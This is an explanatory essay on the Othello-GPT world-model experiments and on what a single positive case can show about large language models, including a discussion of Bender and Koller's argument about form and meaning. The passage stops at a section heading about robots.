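# What toy world-model experiments show about large language models: existence proofs and typical-case claims

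## The Othello experiments and the terms needed to read them

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that continues lists of moves from the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained it only on such lists, without the rules or any picture of a board. They found that its internal activity still encoded the positions of the discs. When they altered that encoding, the network's moves changed to fit the altered board.

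Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also learn by predicting what comes next in a sequence, though they train mostly on human text. This similarity is why a result about a board game has drawn so much attention. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025) calls the Othello work perhaps the most widely cited evidence that language models form models of the world. Researchers disagree about whether a small network trained on one game can support a conclusion about the models people use every day.

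Othello-GPT is a toy model, meaning a small network that researchers train from scratch on a simple task they fully understand. A short program can turn any list of Othello moves into a board, so researchers can check every guess about the network's internal activity against the right answer. A web-trained model learns first from a very large body of human text and code, and usually goes through further training, for instance to follow instructions. The most capable web-trained models at any given time are called frontier models. Nobody has the right answers in advance for web-trained models. Kenneth Li (2023) wrote in The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* that the Othello board sums up everything in the past moves that matters for predicting the next one, whereas for real language models researchers know at best a small fraction of the world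 model they would be looking for.

### Learning from lists of moves

Two players, Black and White, share an eight-by-eight board. Four discs occupy the centre at the start, and Black moves first. On each move, a player places a disc on an empty square so that one or more enemy discs lie in an unbroken straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own colour. Those enemy discs then change colour. A player who has no such move passes. A single move can recolour discs on the far side of the board, and the same disc may change colour several times in a game, so working out the position from the list of moves requires keeping track of these changes.

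Next-token prediction means training a network to assign probabilities to the next item, or token, in a sequence. A language model's tokens are words or pieces of words. Othello-GPT's vocabulary consists of the 60 squares on which a player can place a disc (the four centre squares are full from the start), and a game is a sequence of these tokens, written as E3, D3, C4 and so on. The network receives each square only as an index number, such as 4 for A4 or 58 for H6. The input doesn't show that B4 and C4 are neighbours or what colour any disc is.

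The network is a transformer, the architecture on which current language models rest. It has eight layers and, according to Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, 25.3 million parameters. At each move in the list every layer produces a vector of 512 numbers, the network's activations, and after the last layer the network gives a probability to each of the 60 squares. Training adjusts the parameters so as to shrink

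−log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where yₜ is the move that came next in the recorded game. Suppose a position allows ten legal moves and the record picks among them at random. No predictor can then do better in the long run than to put a tenth on each of the ten and nothing elsewhere. On random games, in other words, training favours legality and is indifferent to winning.

Li and colleagues trained separate networks on two sets of games. The championship set came from two online archives of expert play, with 132,921 and 7,605 games, a fifth of which they kept for validation. The synthetic set had 20 million training games and about 3.8 million validation games, all legal but otherwise random.

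The legality test checked each network's most probable move at every step of games outside the training set. That move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the network trained on synthetic games, 5.17% for the one trained on championship games, and 93.29% for an untrained network. The 0.01% figure covers only the top move. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability the network assigns to illegal squares grows as the game goes on, reaching 7.1% by move 58. A program that drew moves at random from the network's probabilities, instead of always taking the most probable one, would therefore break the rules noticeably more often near the end of a game.

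The researchers tested whether the network had simply memorized its training games, although Othello has far too many possible games for that to be likely. They built a new training set of 20 million games, none of which opened at C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of the tree of possible games. They then trained a fresh network on this set, and its error rate on sequences absent from its training was 0.02%. Some boards from the missing quarter still arose during training, because different orders of moves can lead to the same position. But the network receives only move lists, and none from that quarter were in its training set.

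### What counts as a world model

Legal play shows that the network can tell legal squares from illegal ones, but not how it does so. Li and colleagues considered two possibilities. The network might rely on "surface statistics", a long list of correlations among moves, or it might have a world model, by which they meant an understandable model of the process that produces the sequences. In Othello, that process has a state, which consists of the contents of the 64 squares and the player to move, and rules, which determine the moves a state allows and how each move changes the state.

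*World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, finds no universally accepted definition of "world model" and notes that the label now covers video generators, planning systems, and simulators for medicine and climate science. The definition in *From Tokens to States* (2026) is so broad that every language model meets it, even Othello-GPT before training, because the text so far counts as the state, the choice of the next token as the action, and adding that token to the text as the transition.

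The claims worth arguing about concern whether the network internally represents the board, as distinct from the list of moves. The weakest claim is that a researcher can read the state of the board from the network's activity. A stronger claim is that the network also uses that state to make its predictions. The strongest is that it does so consistently, treating any two move lists that lead to the same position as equivalent, which has to be tested separately. Anyone who reports a world model ought to say which of these claims their evidence supports.

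### Reading the board with probes

Li and colleagues used probes to read the board state from Othello-GPT's activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact about what a network is processing from the network's activations, while the network itself stays frozen. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews many studies that use probes on language, where the fact is typically grammatical, such as a word's part of speech. For Othello-GPT, Li and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of the 64 squares at each layer to classify the square as black, white or empty.

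The first probes were linear, meaning that they computed a weighted sum of the activations for each answer and picked the largest. Their error rate was at least 20% in every layer, against 27 to 29% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer, which can combine activations in more complicated ways, did much better. At the seventh layer they misjudged only 1.7% of squares, against 26.2% on an untrained network. (For the championship network the best figure was 9.4%.) The untrained network is the right comparison because a probe can beat blind guessing even if the network has learned nothing. A probe that always answers "empty" is right more than half the time, and even random weights pass on some information about which moves have occurred.

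These results did not impress Mitchell. A non-linear probe is itself a small neural network, and it is trained directly on the correct boards, which Othello-GPT never was. If the activations held only a compressed copy of the move list, a sufficiently powerful probe could work out the board from that copy, and its success would not show that Othello-GPT had done so. The untrained network partly answers this objection, because its activations also keep some trace of the moves, yet the same probes recovered the board poorly from them. But a trained network might store the move list in a form that a probe can exploit more easily, without ever computing a board.

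Even if the activations do encode the board, the network may not use it, and a better probe would not remove this problem. Belinkov attributes the problem to the method. Researchers train the network for one task and the probe for another, so the probe's success shows something about the activations but may have no bearing on the network's output. He describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who trained models on data in which a certain linguistic property never varied and so could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations.

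Li's essay in The Gradient illustrates this with a parable. A crow outside a window hears two friends call out their Othello moves, and after some weeks it begins to call out legal moves too. The friends later find birdseed on the windowsill, arranged like their last board position. A probe provides the same kind of evidence as the seeds. To learn whether the crow relies on the seeds, someone has to rearrange them and listen to what it calls next.

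### Changing the board

Rearranging the seeds is an intervention: a deliberate change to a network's internal activity, made to see whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. Li and colleagues proceeded as follows. They fed the network a partial game and chose one square, say E6, whose disc they wanted to turn from white to black. They let the network compute as far as a middle layer and then nudged the activations x at the latest move, by gradient descent, until the probe reported the altered board B′:

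x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x.

Here p(x) is the probe's answer, L measures how far that answer is from B′, and α sets the size of each nudge. The researchers then ran the next layer and made the same change again, repeating this through the last layer. The repetition was necessary because later layers also use information from before the edit, which tends to restore the original disc.

The altered board has N legal moves. The researchers compared these with the network's N most probable moves and counted every move that appeared in only one of the two lists. The average over 1,000 test cases was 0.12 errors, against 2.68 for the network's unedited predictions. Because the lists are the same length, each wrong move also displaces a legal one and counts as two errors, so an average of 0.12 means about six wrong moves per hundred boards.

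They then ran another 1,000 cases with boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, such as boards with two disconnected groups of discs. The average error was 0.06, against 2.59 without the edit. This test is more telling because no game in the training data could have reached these positions, so the network cannot have got its answers by matching the altered board to a remembered sequence of moves.

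This is quite strong evidence that the network uses the information the probe found, because the edit aims only to change the probe's answer and its formula doesn't refer to legal moves. If the later layers ignored that information and relied on something else, there would be no reason for the edit to produce the right moves. The researchers also used the technique to find which squares a given prediction depends on. In the network trained on synthetic games, these were almost exactly the squares that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one might expect when the players were trying to win.

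### Mine, yours, empty

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had done poorly because of the labels they were trained on, not because the network stored the board in some intrinsically complicated form, as the poor results had seemed to imply. The probes had been trained to classify each square as "black", "white" or "empty". But Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players in turn, and for each square it encodes whether the disc there belongs to the player of the current move. When they trained linear probes to answer "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead, accuracy rose from 75% at best to 99.6%. Non-linear probes on the old labels had reached 98.7% in the same comparison.

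A linear probe failed with the old labels because whether a black disc counts as "mine" or "yours" depends on whose turn it is. Suppose a single direction in activation space represents the square E6, with a positive value for "mine" and a negative value for "yours". A black disc that stays on E6 has a positive value on Black's moves and a negative one on White's. A linear probe for "black" must give that direction one fixed weight, so a weight that helps on odd moves hurts on even ones. A non-linear probe can avoid this problem by combining the direction with information about whose turn it is.

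Interventions also became simpler. To turn a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" vector for that square to the activations at each layer, without gradient descent. The average error was 0.10, about the same as the older method's 0.12. When they added the "empty" vector to erase a disc, the error was 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the older method and 2.73 with no edit.

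This result did much to answer Mitchell's objection. A weighted sum is too simple to reconstruct an Othello board, including the flipped discs, from a list of moves, so if a linear probe can read the board, the network must have done most of the computation. Mitchell reports that she rethought her position because of the result, and that she and some collaborators later tried to disprove the result and failed.

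*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-tested both sets of labels against a floor, the accuracy available from knowing where players placed their discs while ignoring every flip. A non-linear probe on the black, white and empty labels closed only 45% of the gap between that floor and a perfect score, while a linear probe on the relative labels closed 92% of it. So some of the accuracy in the original probe experiment required no tracking of flips, but the 2023 result holds up almost fully under this harder comparison. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) repeated the linear probes and the interventions. The probes were again about 99% accurate, and the interventions again produced almost no errors, even when they edited several squares at once. They also found that the 192 separate directions, three for each square,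 can be recovered from one set of vectors for squares, another for the three possible contents, and a rule for combining them.

In 2022, linear probes failed on a network that did encode the board linearly, because the researchers had described the board as a human spectator would. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". A failed probe may mean either that the network lacks the information or that the researcher picked the wrong labels. This matters for anyone looking for world models elsewhere, because most of what people write about can be sensibly described in many more ways than an Othello square.

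An eight-layer network cannot update the board sixty times in sequence, as a person would after each move, so it has to work out the position in parallel. In the 2023 experiments, a linear probe could separate empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention step, but the colours took until the middle layers. In the first half of the game, the legal moves generally followed from the finished board. From about move 30 onwards, however, the correct moves increasingly appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, even when the researchers required only the squares relevant to the legal moves to be right. Edits to the board still worked late in the game, with an average error of 0.112 against 1.988, so the network does use its board there, but probably alongside some shortcut. Nanda and colleagues suggest that as the board fills up, simpler cues may be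 enough to identify many of the legal squares.

### Two readings of the result

These experiments show at least that next-token prediction can produce an internal representation of what a sequence is about, and that a network can use this representation to make its predictions. This is an existence proof, because one network that does both is enough to refute a claim that it could never happen. Li and colleagues present their work as a test of arguments of this kind, both philosophical and mathematical, that training on sequences is inherently limiting. They end by asking whether the findings carry over to models trained on natural language, and propose experiments to find out.

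Many readers have drawn a broader conclusion from the result, that language models generally build world models. In *Does AI Understand the World?*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2023) first cites Othello-GPT, which he calls a compelling demonstration that large language models build world models, and adds that he has little doubt that models trained on human text build them too. As a separate reason, he notes that a model that has learned to follow instructions in English can often follow them in other languages, which he finds very hard to explain unless the model understands the world to some extent.

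The step from one claim to the other is easy to miss, partly because of the vocabulary. Othello-GPT has the architecture and training objective of a language model, and researchers often call it one. In an essay in The Gradient, Li asks whether language models learn world models and answers that "these language models" are developing them. That is a fair report if "these" means the networks in the experiment, but a reader who wants to learn about chatbots will probably take the phrase to mean the models behind chatbots.

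In *Map Users and Mapmakers*, Wu (2026) examines Ng's interpretation and accepts that the interventions support the claim that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation in prediction. Wu argues that this leaves open, even for Othello-GPT, whether the trained network could infer the rules of another game from examples. The broader reading needs more evidence still, because it concerns other networks, trained on other data, and covers most of what people write about. Mitchell accepts the linear result and calls it impressive, but concluded in 2025 that strong evidence for abstract world models in large language models was still lacking.

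## What one positive case proves

Mitchell and Ng both accept the Othello result but draw different conclusions about language models. They can do so because the result settles some claims about world models and has little bearing on others. To distinguish these claims, let P be the set of networks trained only on next-token prediction, and let W(m, s) mean that network m has a world model of subject s, in one agreed sense of the term.

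| Claim | In symbols | After one positive case |
|---|---|---|
| Impossibility: no such network has a world model of anything | ∀m ∈ P, ∀s: ¬W(m, s) | False |
| Existence: at least one such network has a world model of something | ∃m ∈ P, ∃s: W(m, s) | True |
| Typical case: most do, over a stated population D | Pr[W(m, s)] > ½ for (m, s) drawn from D | Open; the support depends on how researchers picked the case |
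| Single case: this network has a world model of this subject | W(m₀, s₀) | True of the network tested, open for every other |

A single network with a world model proves the existence claim and refutes the impossibility claim, because each is the negation of the other. People usually word the impossibility claim more strongly, as the claim that such networks could never have a world model. The same network refutes that version too, since a network that has a world model shows that having one is possible.

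### Refuting an impossibility claim

Psychologists used this kind of argument long before language models existed. Schlimm (2009), in *Learning from the existence of models*, describes how the American psychologist Clark Hull set out around 1930 to refute the view that learning requires a soul or vital force. Hull and his collaborators built an electric circuit with two switches and a light bulb. At first only one switch lit the bulb. Pressing both together charged a cell in the circuit, and after enough repetitions the other switch lit the bulb by itself, much as Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a bell.

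The vitalists claim that whatever shows this behaviour (G) contains a vital force (H), or ∀x (Gx → Hx). One object with G and without H makes this false, so a purely mechanical circuit that shows the behaviour refutes it, however the circuit works. Schlimm warns that the circuit does not show that mechanical devices in general behave this way, or that lacking a vital force helps. Likewise, Othello-GPT does not show that next-token prediction is always enough to produce a world model. The existence of the network's world model also does not, by itself, show whether it is due to the training objective, the eight layers or the 20 million games.

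A critic can also accept that a device works but deny that it demonstrates the ability in dispute. Hull's circuit reproduced a conditioned reflex, but that doesn't settle whether learning involves anything more. Hull expected his opponents to respond to each new machine by retreating "to more and more inaccessible parts of the psychological terrain". Some of these retreats are evasive, but others replace a broad claim with a narrower one that deserves its own test. For example, Othello-GPT can't refute the claim that no network trained on human prose can model the physical world, because it wasn't trained on prose.

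In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part I* (2024), Millière and Buckner report the broad version of the worry, which is that systems trained on next-token prediction "could not possibly" have world models. They call toy models trained on board-game moves the "clearest existence proof" that transformers can acquire world models from such training alone, but they limit the evidence to "this very simple domain". In *Part II* (2024), they warn that toy models may differ from large language models in architectural details, training objective, data and size.

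Othello-GPT presumably came to represent the board because, beyond a certain point, it could not improve its predictions without doing so. Millière and Buckner say that a large language model would come to represent a subject in the same way only if its training text contained enough information about that subject, and if the pressure to predict well were strong enough to push the model past the shortcuts that neural networks tend to learn. They say that neither condition is guaranteed in advance, and in 2024 they saw limited evidence that most existing models met them. The Othello result can't show whether language models meet these conditions, because in Othello the list of moves completely determines the board.

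Plural nouns make it easy to lose track of which claim is being made. *From Tokens to States* says that language models "demonstrably build internal world-model representations". Without a quantifier, this could mean that some models have built some such representations, or that most models build them for most of what they discuss. English allows the weaker reading, as in "mosquitoes carry malaria", which is true although most mosquitoes don't.

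### What "most" refers to

A typical-case claim is about a proportion, and a proportion needs a population. Let x be an input, such as a question or an unfinished game, and let W(m, s, x) mean that model m uses a world model of subject s when it handles x. The claim is then about

p = Pr[W(m, s, x)], with (m, s, x) drawn from D,

and "most" means that p exceeds one half, or some stricter threshold that the speaker ought to state. Inputs belong in the formula because one network may treat different inputs differently. Othello-GPT probably relies on shortcuts late in the game, so even for this one network the answer may depend on whether D contains mostly openings or mostly endgames.

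The choice of D can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a language model has world models of two subjects out of ten, and 70% of its users' questions are about those two. If it uses the relevant world model whenever the subject comes up, someone counting subjects can correctly say that it usually lacks a world model, while someone counting questions can correctly say that it usually has one. A survey of language models involves the same choice, since it might count every released model once or weight each by how much people use it.

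Even if every subject has some language model with a world model of it, any given language model may have world models of very few subjects. If there are ten models and ten subjects, and each model has a world model of exactly one subject that no other model shares, then every subject is covered. But a user who picks a model and a subject at random will find a world model only a tenth of the time. A growing list of positive results from different networks on different tasks could reflect a situation like this or a much more general tendency to form world models, and a reader could not tell which from the length of the list.

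### Other proofs of possibility

In mathematics, existence proofs are deductions. Schlimm gives the example of non-Euclidean geometry, which Beltrami and Klein showed to be consistent by finding mathematical structures that satisfied Bolyai and Lobachevsky's axioms. No measurement could overturn that result. The existence proof from Othello is strong empirical evidence, but it depends on the researchers having interpreted their probes and interventions correctly.

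There are also theorems about transformers, and these answer a different question. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey results that treat a transformer as a device that reads a string and accepts or rejects it. The number of layers stays fixed while the strings may grow to any length, and the theorems compare what such a device can recognise with what various classes of logical circuit can compute. A positive theorem of this kind has the form

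∃θ ∀x: T(x; θ) = f(x).

In words, some setting θ of the parameters makes the transformer T compute the function f on every input. The formula contains no training data or training procedure. In practice, a model gets its parameters from training, which may never reach θ.

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) distinguishes expressibility, whether a transformer can solve a problem at all, from learnability, whether standard methods can train one to solve it. According to *Mind The Gap* (2025), conventional training fails to find solutions that researchers can construct directly, even for relatively simple problems, and it more easily finds shallow parallel algorithms than deep sequential ones.

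If training produces a network with some property, then suitable parameters exist, but training may fail to find parameters that do exist. Othello-GPT therefore shows that ordinary training on move lists can reach parameters that represent the board, which no expressibility theorem establishes. However, a theorem holds for every input, whereas the Othello researchers could test only a sample of games.

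Philosophers of science have a related notion, the how-possibly explanation. Verreault-Julien (2018), in *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?*, says that it establishes a possible explanation of something, while a how-actually explanation establishes the actual one. In this account, models only supply evidence for such claims. Suppose a chatbot reads a story in which several people move a book around a house, and then correctly says where the book is. Othello-GPT helps make credible the explanation that the chatbot kept an internal record of the book's location and updated it as it read. But the chatbot might have picked the last room mentioned near the word "book", so showing how it actually got the answer would take evidence from the chatbot itself. The interventions on Othello-GPT support an actual explanation of its own legal moves because the researchers carried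 them out on that network.

### How the choice of case changes its weight

One positive case can support a typical-case claim, sometimes strongly, and how much depends on how the case came to be tested. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a certain kind of model forms world models either in 90% of subjects or in 10% of them, and that a test detects them without error. A researcher draws one subject at random, and the model passes. The likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result was under each hypothesis, is

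Pr(pass | 90%) / Pr(pass | 10%) = 0.9 / 0.1 = 9.

The result favours the 90% hypothesis by nine to one. Someone who started with even odds should now give it a probability of 90%, and if a second random subject also passed, the ratio would rise to 81 to one.

Now suppose the researcher chooses a subject that looks promising, with few rules, a small state and plenty of data. If world models form in only 10% of subjects, those will tend to be the easy ones, so the chosen subject will probably be among them. Say it passes with probability 0.99 under the 90% hypothesis and 0.95 under the 10% hypothesis. The likelihood ratio is then 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, which raises the probability of the 90% hypothesis from 50% to only 51%. The test was as accurate as before and the model did as well, but a pass was likely under either hypothesis, so it is almost no evidence about which one is true.

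A failure in the same promising subject would have been more informative. Its probability is 0.01 under the 90% hypothesis and 0.05 under the 10% hypothesis, so it would have favoured the 10% hypothesis by five to one.

The same pass can be very strong evidence that world models form at all. If we add a third hypothesis, that they never form, and give the test a 1% false positive rate, a pass in the chosen subject favours the 10% hypothesis over "never" by about 95 to one. It still hardly distinguishes 10% from 90%. The Othello experiments leave us in roughly this position. They are strong evidence against "never" but only slight evidence for "usually", because researchers did not pick Othello at random from the subjects people discuss with chatbots. It is a simple game, which makes it convenient to study and probably easier for a network to learn.

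Errors in the test weaken the evidence even from a random sample. If one in five subjects without a world model passes anyway, perhaps because a powerful probe computes the world state itself, the probability of a pass becomes 0.92 under the 90% hypothesis and 0.28 under the 10% hypothesis. The likelihood ratio for a randomly chosen subject that passes falls from 9 to about 3.3.

### One success in a hundred runs

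Suppose researchers train a hundred networks in the same way, apart from their random starting parameters, and just one ends up with a world model. That one network is enough to prove the existence claim and refute the impossibility claim, even though the other 99 lack a world model. But the typical-case claim, that networks trained this way usually develop world models, looks false.

The hundred attempts also gave the test a hundred chances to be wrong. If it wrongly passes one network in a hundred, and none of the networks has a world model, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The researchers would need to check the successful network with a different kind of test, such as an intervention if they first used a probe, and tell readers about the other 99.

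Something similar happened with arithmetic, which isn't a world model but raises the same question about training. In *MicroAdder*, Zarechnev (2026) trained very small transformers to add two ten-digit numbers. With one training recipe, a 75-parameter network learned to do this from only about one random start in ten. Zarechnev then changed the recipe to include many more sums with long chains of carries, such as 9,999,999,999 + 1, and to phase them out on a fixed schedule instead of whenever accuracy rose. With the new recipe, a nearly identical 74-parameter network learned from all three random starts he tried.

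If the success rate were still 10%, three successes out of three would happen one time in a thousand, so the improvement is almost certainly real. But they would happen one time in eight if the rate were only 50%, so they do not establish that the new recipe always works. The summary "networks of this size usually fail to learn addition" was fair under the first recipe but wrong under the second, so the definition of a population of models has to include how they are trained.

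### A network built by hand

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) presents a compiler that turns a program into the parameters of a transformer, with no training. One of the programs determines whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. Each position starts with its own digit, and the first position counts as finished. At every layer, the next position combines its own digit with the result of its finished neighbour on the left and becomes finished too. For a string of N digits, the last position holds the answer after N − 1 layers.

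A programmer could likewise build a transformer that tracks an Othello board and plays legal moves. Whether this would refute the impossibility claim depends on what the sceptic meant by a string predictor. The hand-built network would refute the claim that a system that only takes in strings and puts out probabilities cannot contain a model of a board, but not the claim that training on strings could never produce one, because the programmer supplied the model. The set P at the start of this section excludes the network for that reason. Othello-GPT refutes both claims because it acquired its board model by training on strings.

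Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains AdderBoard, a public leaderboard for the smallest transformers that can add ten-digit numbers, with separate categories for hand-coded and trained networks. The smallest hand-coded entry has 10 parameters and the smallest trained entry has 62, although Zarechnev has since got down to 57. These figures roughly measure the gap between what a transformer can express and what people have managed to train, at least for addition.

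Shaw and colleagues also proved a result that explains part of the gap. If a component of a program can be removed without changing any of the program's answers on the training examples, the compiled network contains parameters that can take any value without affecting those answers. In that case, the training data do not single out the intended algorithm, and a network could fit every example and still give wrong answers on other inputs.

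### When a toy network fails

The same logic applies to negative results. A toy network that learns to predict its sequences without forming a world model refutes the claim that all such networks form one. It does not show that failure is common, or that a given frontier model fails. It is inconsistent to dismiss Othello-GPT because it is a toy while citing another toy network's failure as evidence about chatbots, or to accept Othello-GPT as evidence while dismissing the failures. A failure on a task that researchers designed to be hard is also weak evidence about most tasks, as is a success on an easy one.

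A negative result is in one respect harder to establish than a positive one. If a network works, all the conditions for success were in place, but a failure may be due to too little data, a poor training recipe or an architecture that cannot do the job. Shaw and colleagues begin their paper by asking which of these explains the poor results of transformers on tests of reasoning. Under Zarechnev's first recipe, someone who tried five random starts would have seen only failures 59% of the time, and might well have concluded that the network was too small to learn addition. A researcher may also fail to detect what a network has learned, as happened with the first linear probes of Othello-GPT.

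Unlike any number of failed training runs, a theorem can prove that no setting of a network's parameters computes a function, and so no training method will find one. But the theorem applies only to the systems it describes. Kolaitis and Sengupta stress that apparently small choices, such as how precisely the network stores numbers, can change what a transformer can compute, and that transformers that write out intermediate steps are strictly more powerful than those that answer at once. A limit proved for a transformer that answers at once may not apply to a chatbot that writes out its reasoning first.

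People can read a negative result too broadly, as they did with Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's work on perceptrons, an early kind of neural network. In 1969 they proved that single-layer perceptrons can learn only problems in which a weighted sum separates the right answers from the wrong ones. Minsky and Papert proved nothing comparable about networks with more layers, but wrote that there was "no reason to suppose" that the perceptron's virtues would carry over to them. According to Schlimm, research on such networks then nearly stopped. It picked up again in the 1980s, after David Rumelhart and his colleagues found a way to train networks with several layers and declared that the earlier pessimism had been "misplaced".

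## The sceptical arguments a positive case can answer

Bender and Koller (2020) make a much-discussed sceptical argument about meaning rather than world models. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), they claim that a system trained only to predict strings cannot learn meaning, even in principle. They were responding to researchers who had begun to describe models such as BERT and GPT-2 as understanding text, but they do not think that a different model or more text would help. Whether a network that plays Othello can refute them depends on what they count as meaning and which step of their argument the network is evidence against.

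### Form and meaning

Bender and Koller use "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, the bytes of a text file or the movements of a speaker's mouth. People produce forms for a purpose, for instance to inform someone or to ask for something, and this purpose is the communicative intent. Meaning is then a relation

M ⊆ E × I,

that is, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is an intent it can evoke. Someone who says "Open the window!" wants a particular window open, and a listener understands the sentence by working out i from e.

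Listeners use an expression's conventional or standing meaning, which stays the same across uses, to help infer the speaker's intent. A language such as English supplies a relation C ⊆ E × S between expressions and standing meanings. Bender and Koller require only that standing meanings have interpretations, such as a way of testing a sentence for truth against a model of the world, and do not commit to a theory of what standing meanings are. They illustrate the difference between standing meaning and intent with an example from the psychologist Herbert Clark: "Never ask two China trips to the same party." The standing meaning of "China trip" is a journey, and the listener has to infer that the speaker means people who have just been on one.

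The argument has four steps:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language.
2. The training data of a language model contain only expressions.
3. Expressions alone do not carry enough signal for a system to learn what they are related to.
4. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning.

Steps 1 and 2 are largely matters of definition. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only on string prediction, so the model receives only strings. An experiment can challenge only step 3, which says what a learner could extract from those strings.

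Bender and Koller's definition also limits their argument to systems trained only on form. They exempt systems that learn from data in which people have marked semantic relations between texts, because such data contain more than form. So even if the argument is sound for pure string predictors, it does not directly settle what a chatbot can learn from further training after pretraining.

### The octopus and the Java programs

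Bender and Koller support step 3 mainly with thought experiments. In the best-known one, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and type messages to each other through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

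The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but it can answer acceptably with "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said in reply to similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks for help in making a weapon. The octopus cannot give any useful help. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the same plea, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

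The octopus lacks several things at once, including any experience of life on land. A second thought experiment, about the programming language Java, is cleaner because a program's meaning is the function from its inputs to its outputs. Suppose someone trains a model of any type, for as long as they like, on all the well-formed Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model sees no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs. They then ask the model to execute a program. Bender and Koller agree that this would be "patently unfair", and they argue that it is unfair for the very reason they want to show, which is that Java code by itself contains no information about how to run it.

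These stories make the argument partly about behaviour. Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, because it could not connect what it says to the world. This prediction makes their position more open to refutation than a purely verbal claim about the word "meaning".

Bender and Koller narrow their claim in some of their replies to objections. They accept that a system could learn meaning from text combined with other data, such as photographs, to the extent that these data reflect what speakers intend. Colleagues had also pointed out that the Java code on GitHub includes unit tests, which check whether other code gives the right output for a given input. Bender and Koller agree that a system could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these tests. But they add that the system's human developer would first have to equip it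 to identify and interpret the tests, and that the system would then have partial grounding as well as form.

They also responded in advance to the kind of evidence the Othello experiments later produced. They say that a network's internal representations capture some aspects of meaning, such as which words are similar. But in their view, these representations are neither standing meanings, because the representations lack interpretations, nor communicative intents, because they are not enough to build a coconut catapult correctly.

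Another of their replies suggests that Bender and Koller could maintain their argument almost regardless of how well a system performed. Some systems learn to translate between two languages from separate collections of text in each, without any translated examples. Bender and Koller write that if these systems became as accurate as those that learn from translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they would infer from this that accurate translation does not require understanding either language. A vitalist could similarly have responded to Hull's circuit by deciding that a conditioned reflex had never needed a vital force.

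### Whether the board lies outside the moves

The Othello result counts against step 3 only if the board lies outside the language of move lists, as a window lies outside the sentence "Open the window!" There is a good case that it does. The training data contain no references to discs, colours or flips. Bender and Koller allow communicative intents to concern abstract worlds, such as bank accounts, computer file systems or a world only in the speaker's mind, so the lack of a physical board should not matter. The network's representations also seem to have interpretations of the required kind. "E6 holds one of my discs" is true or false of a position, and when researchers changed what the network encoded about a square, its moves changed accordingly.

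Bender and Koller say that meaning cannot be just a relation between form and some "deep syntax", such as a diagram of how the words in a sentence depend on one another, because a system could perhaps learn such diagrams from form alone. They could reply that the board may also be deep syntax in this sense. Two lists of moves that lead to the same position, with the same player to move, have exactly the same legal continuations, and lists that lead to different positions usually have different ones. Someone with enough lists could therefore group them by their continuations and arrive at something close to the positions of the game, without knowing that it is played with discs. On this view the board is a compact description of the grammar of move lists, and Bender and Koller accept that language models learn a good deal of grammar.

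Sceptics could also say that the interpretation comes from the researchers. Millière and Buckner describe a common worry that representations without a connection to the world have meaning only for an external interpreter. Researchers labelled a direction in the network's activations "mine, at E6". The interventions answer part of this worry, because the network's later layers respond to that direction as they should if it stands for a disc. However, those layers use it only to choose the next token, so it still connects strings only to other strings.

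If everything that a system can recover from strings counts as deep syntax, as the reply suggests, step 3 is true by definition and no longer gives any reason to expect the octopus to fail. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, separate two claims. They say that if meaning is a matter of which real objects or situations an expression picks out, a system that has only strings clearly cannot grasp it. Bender and Koller go further and claim that such a system cannot even emulate understanding, because it has no way to learn how to interpret the strings.

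Othello-GPT counts against the claim about emulation, if that claim is meant to hold for every subject. The network learned from lists of moves alone to respond to positions, including impossible ones, much as someone who knew the rules would. It has no bearing on the claim about picking out objects, because nothing connects its token E6 to a square on an actual board.

The result also has no bearing on communicative intent, because the synthetic games were random and there was no intent behind the moves to recover. Bender and Koller claim that a system can learn neither M, the relation between form and intents, nor C, the relation between form and standing meanings, from form alone. At most, the Othello network is a counterexample to something like the claim about C. A sceptic could give up that claim and still hold that language models never grasp what a speaker intends, which is the kind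 of meaning Bender and Koller define.

### Programs that steer a robot

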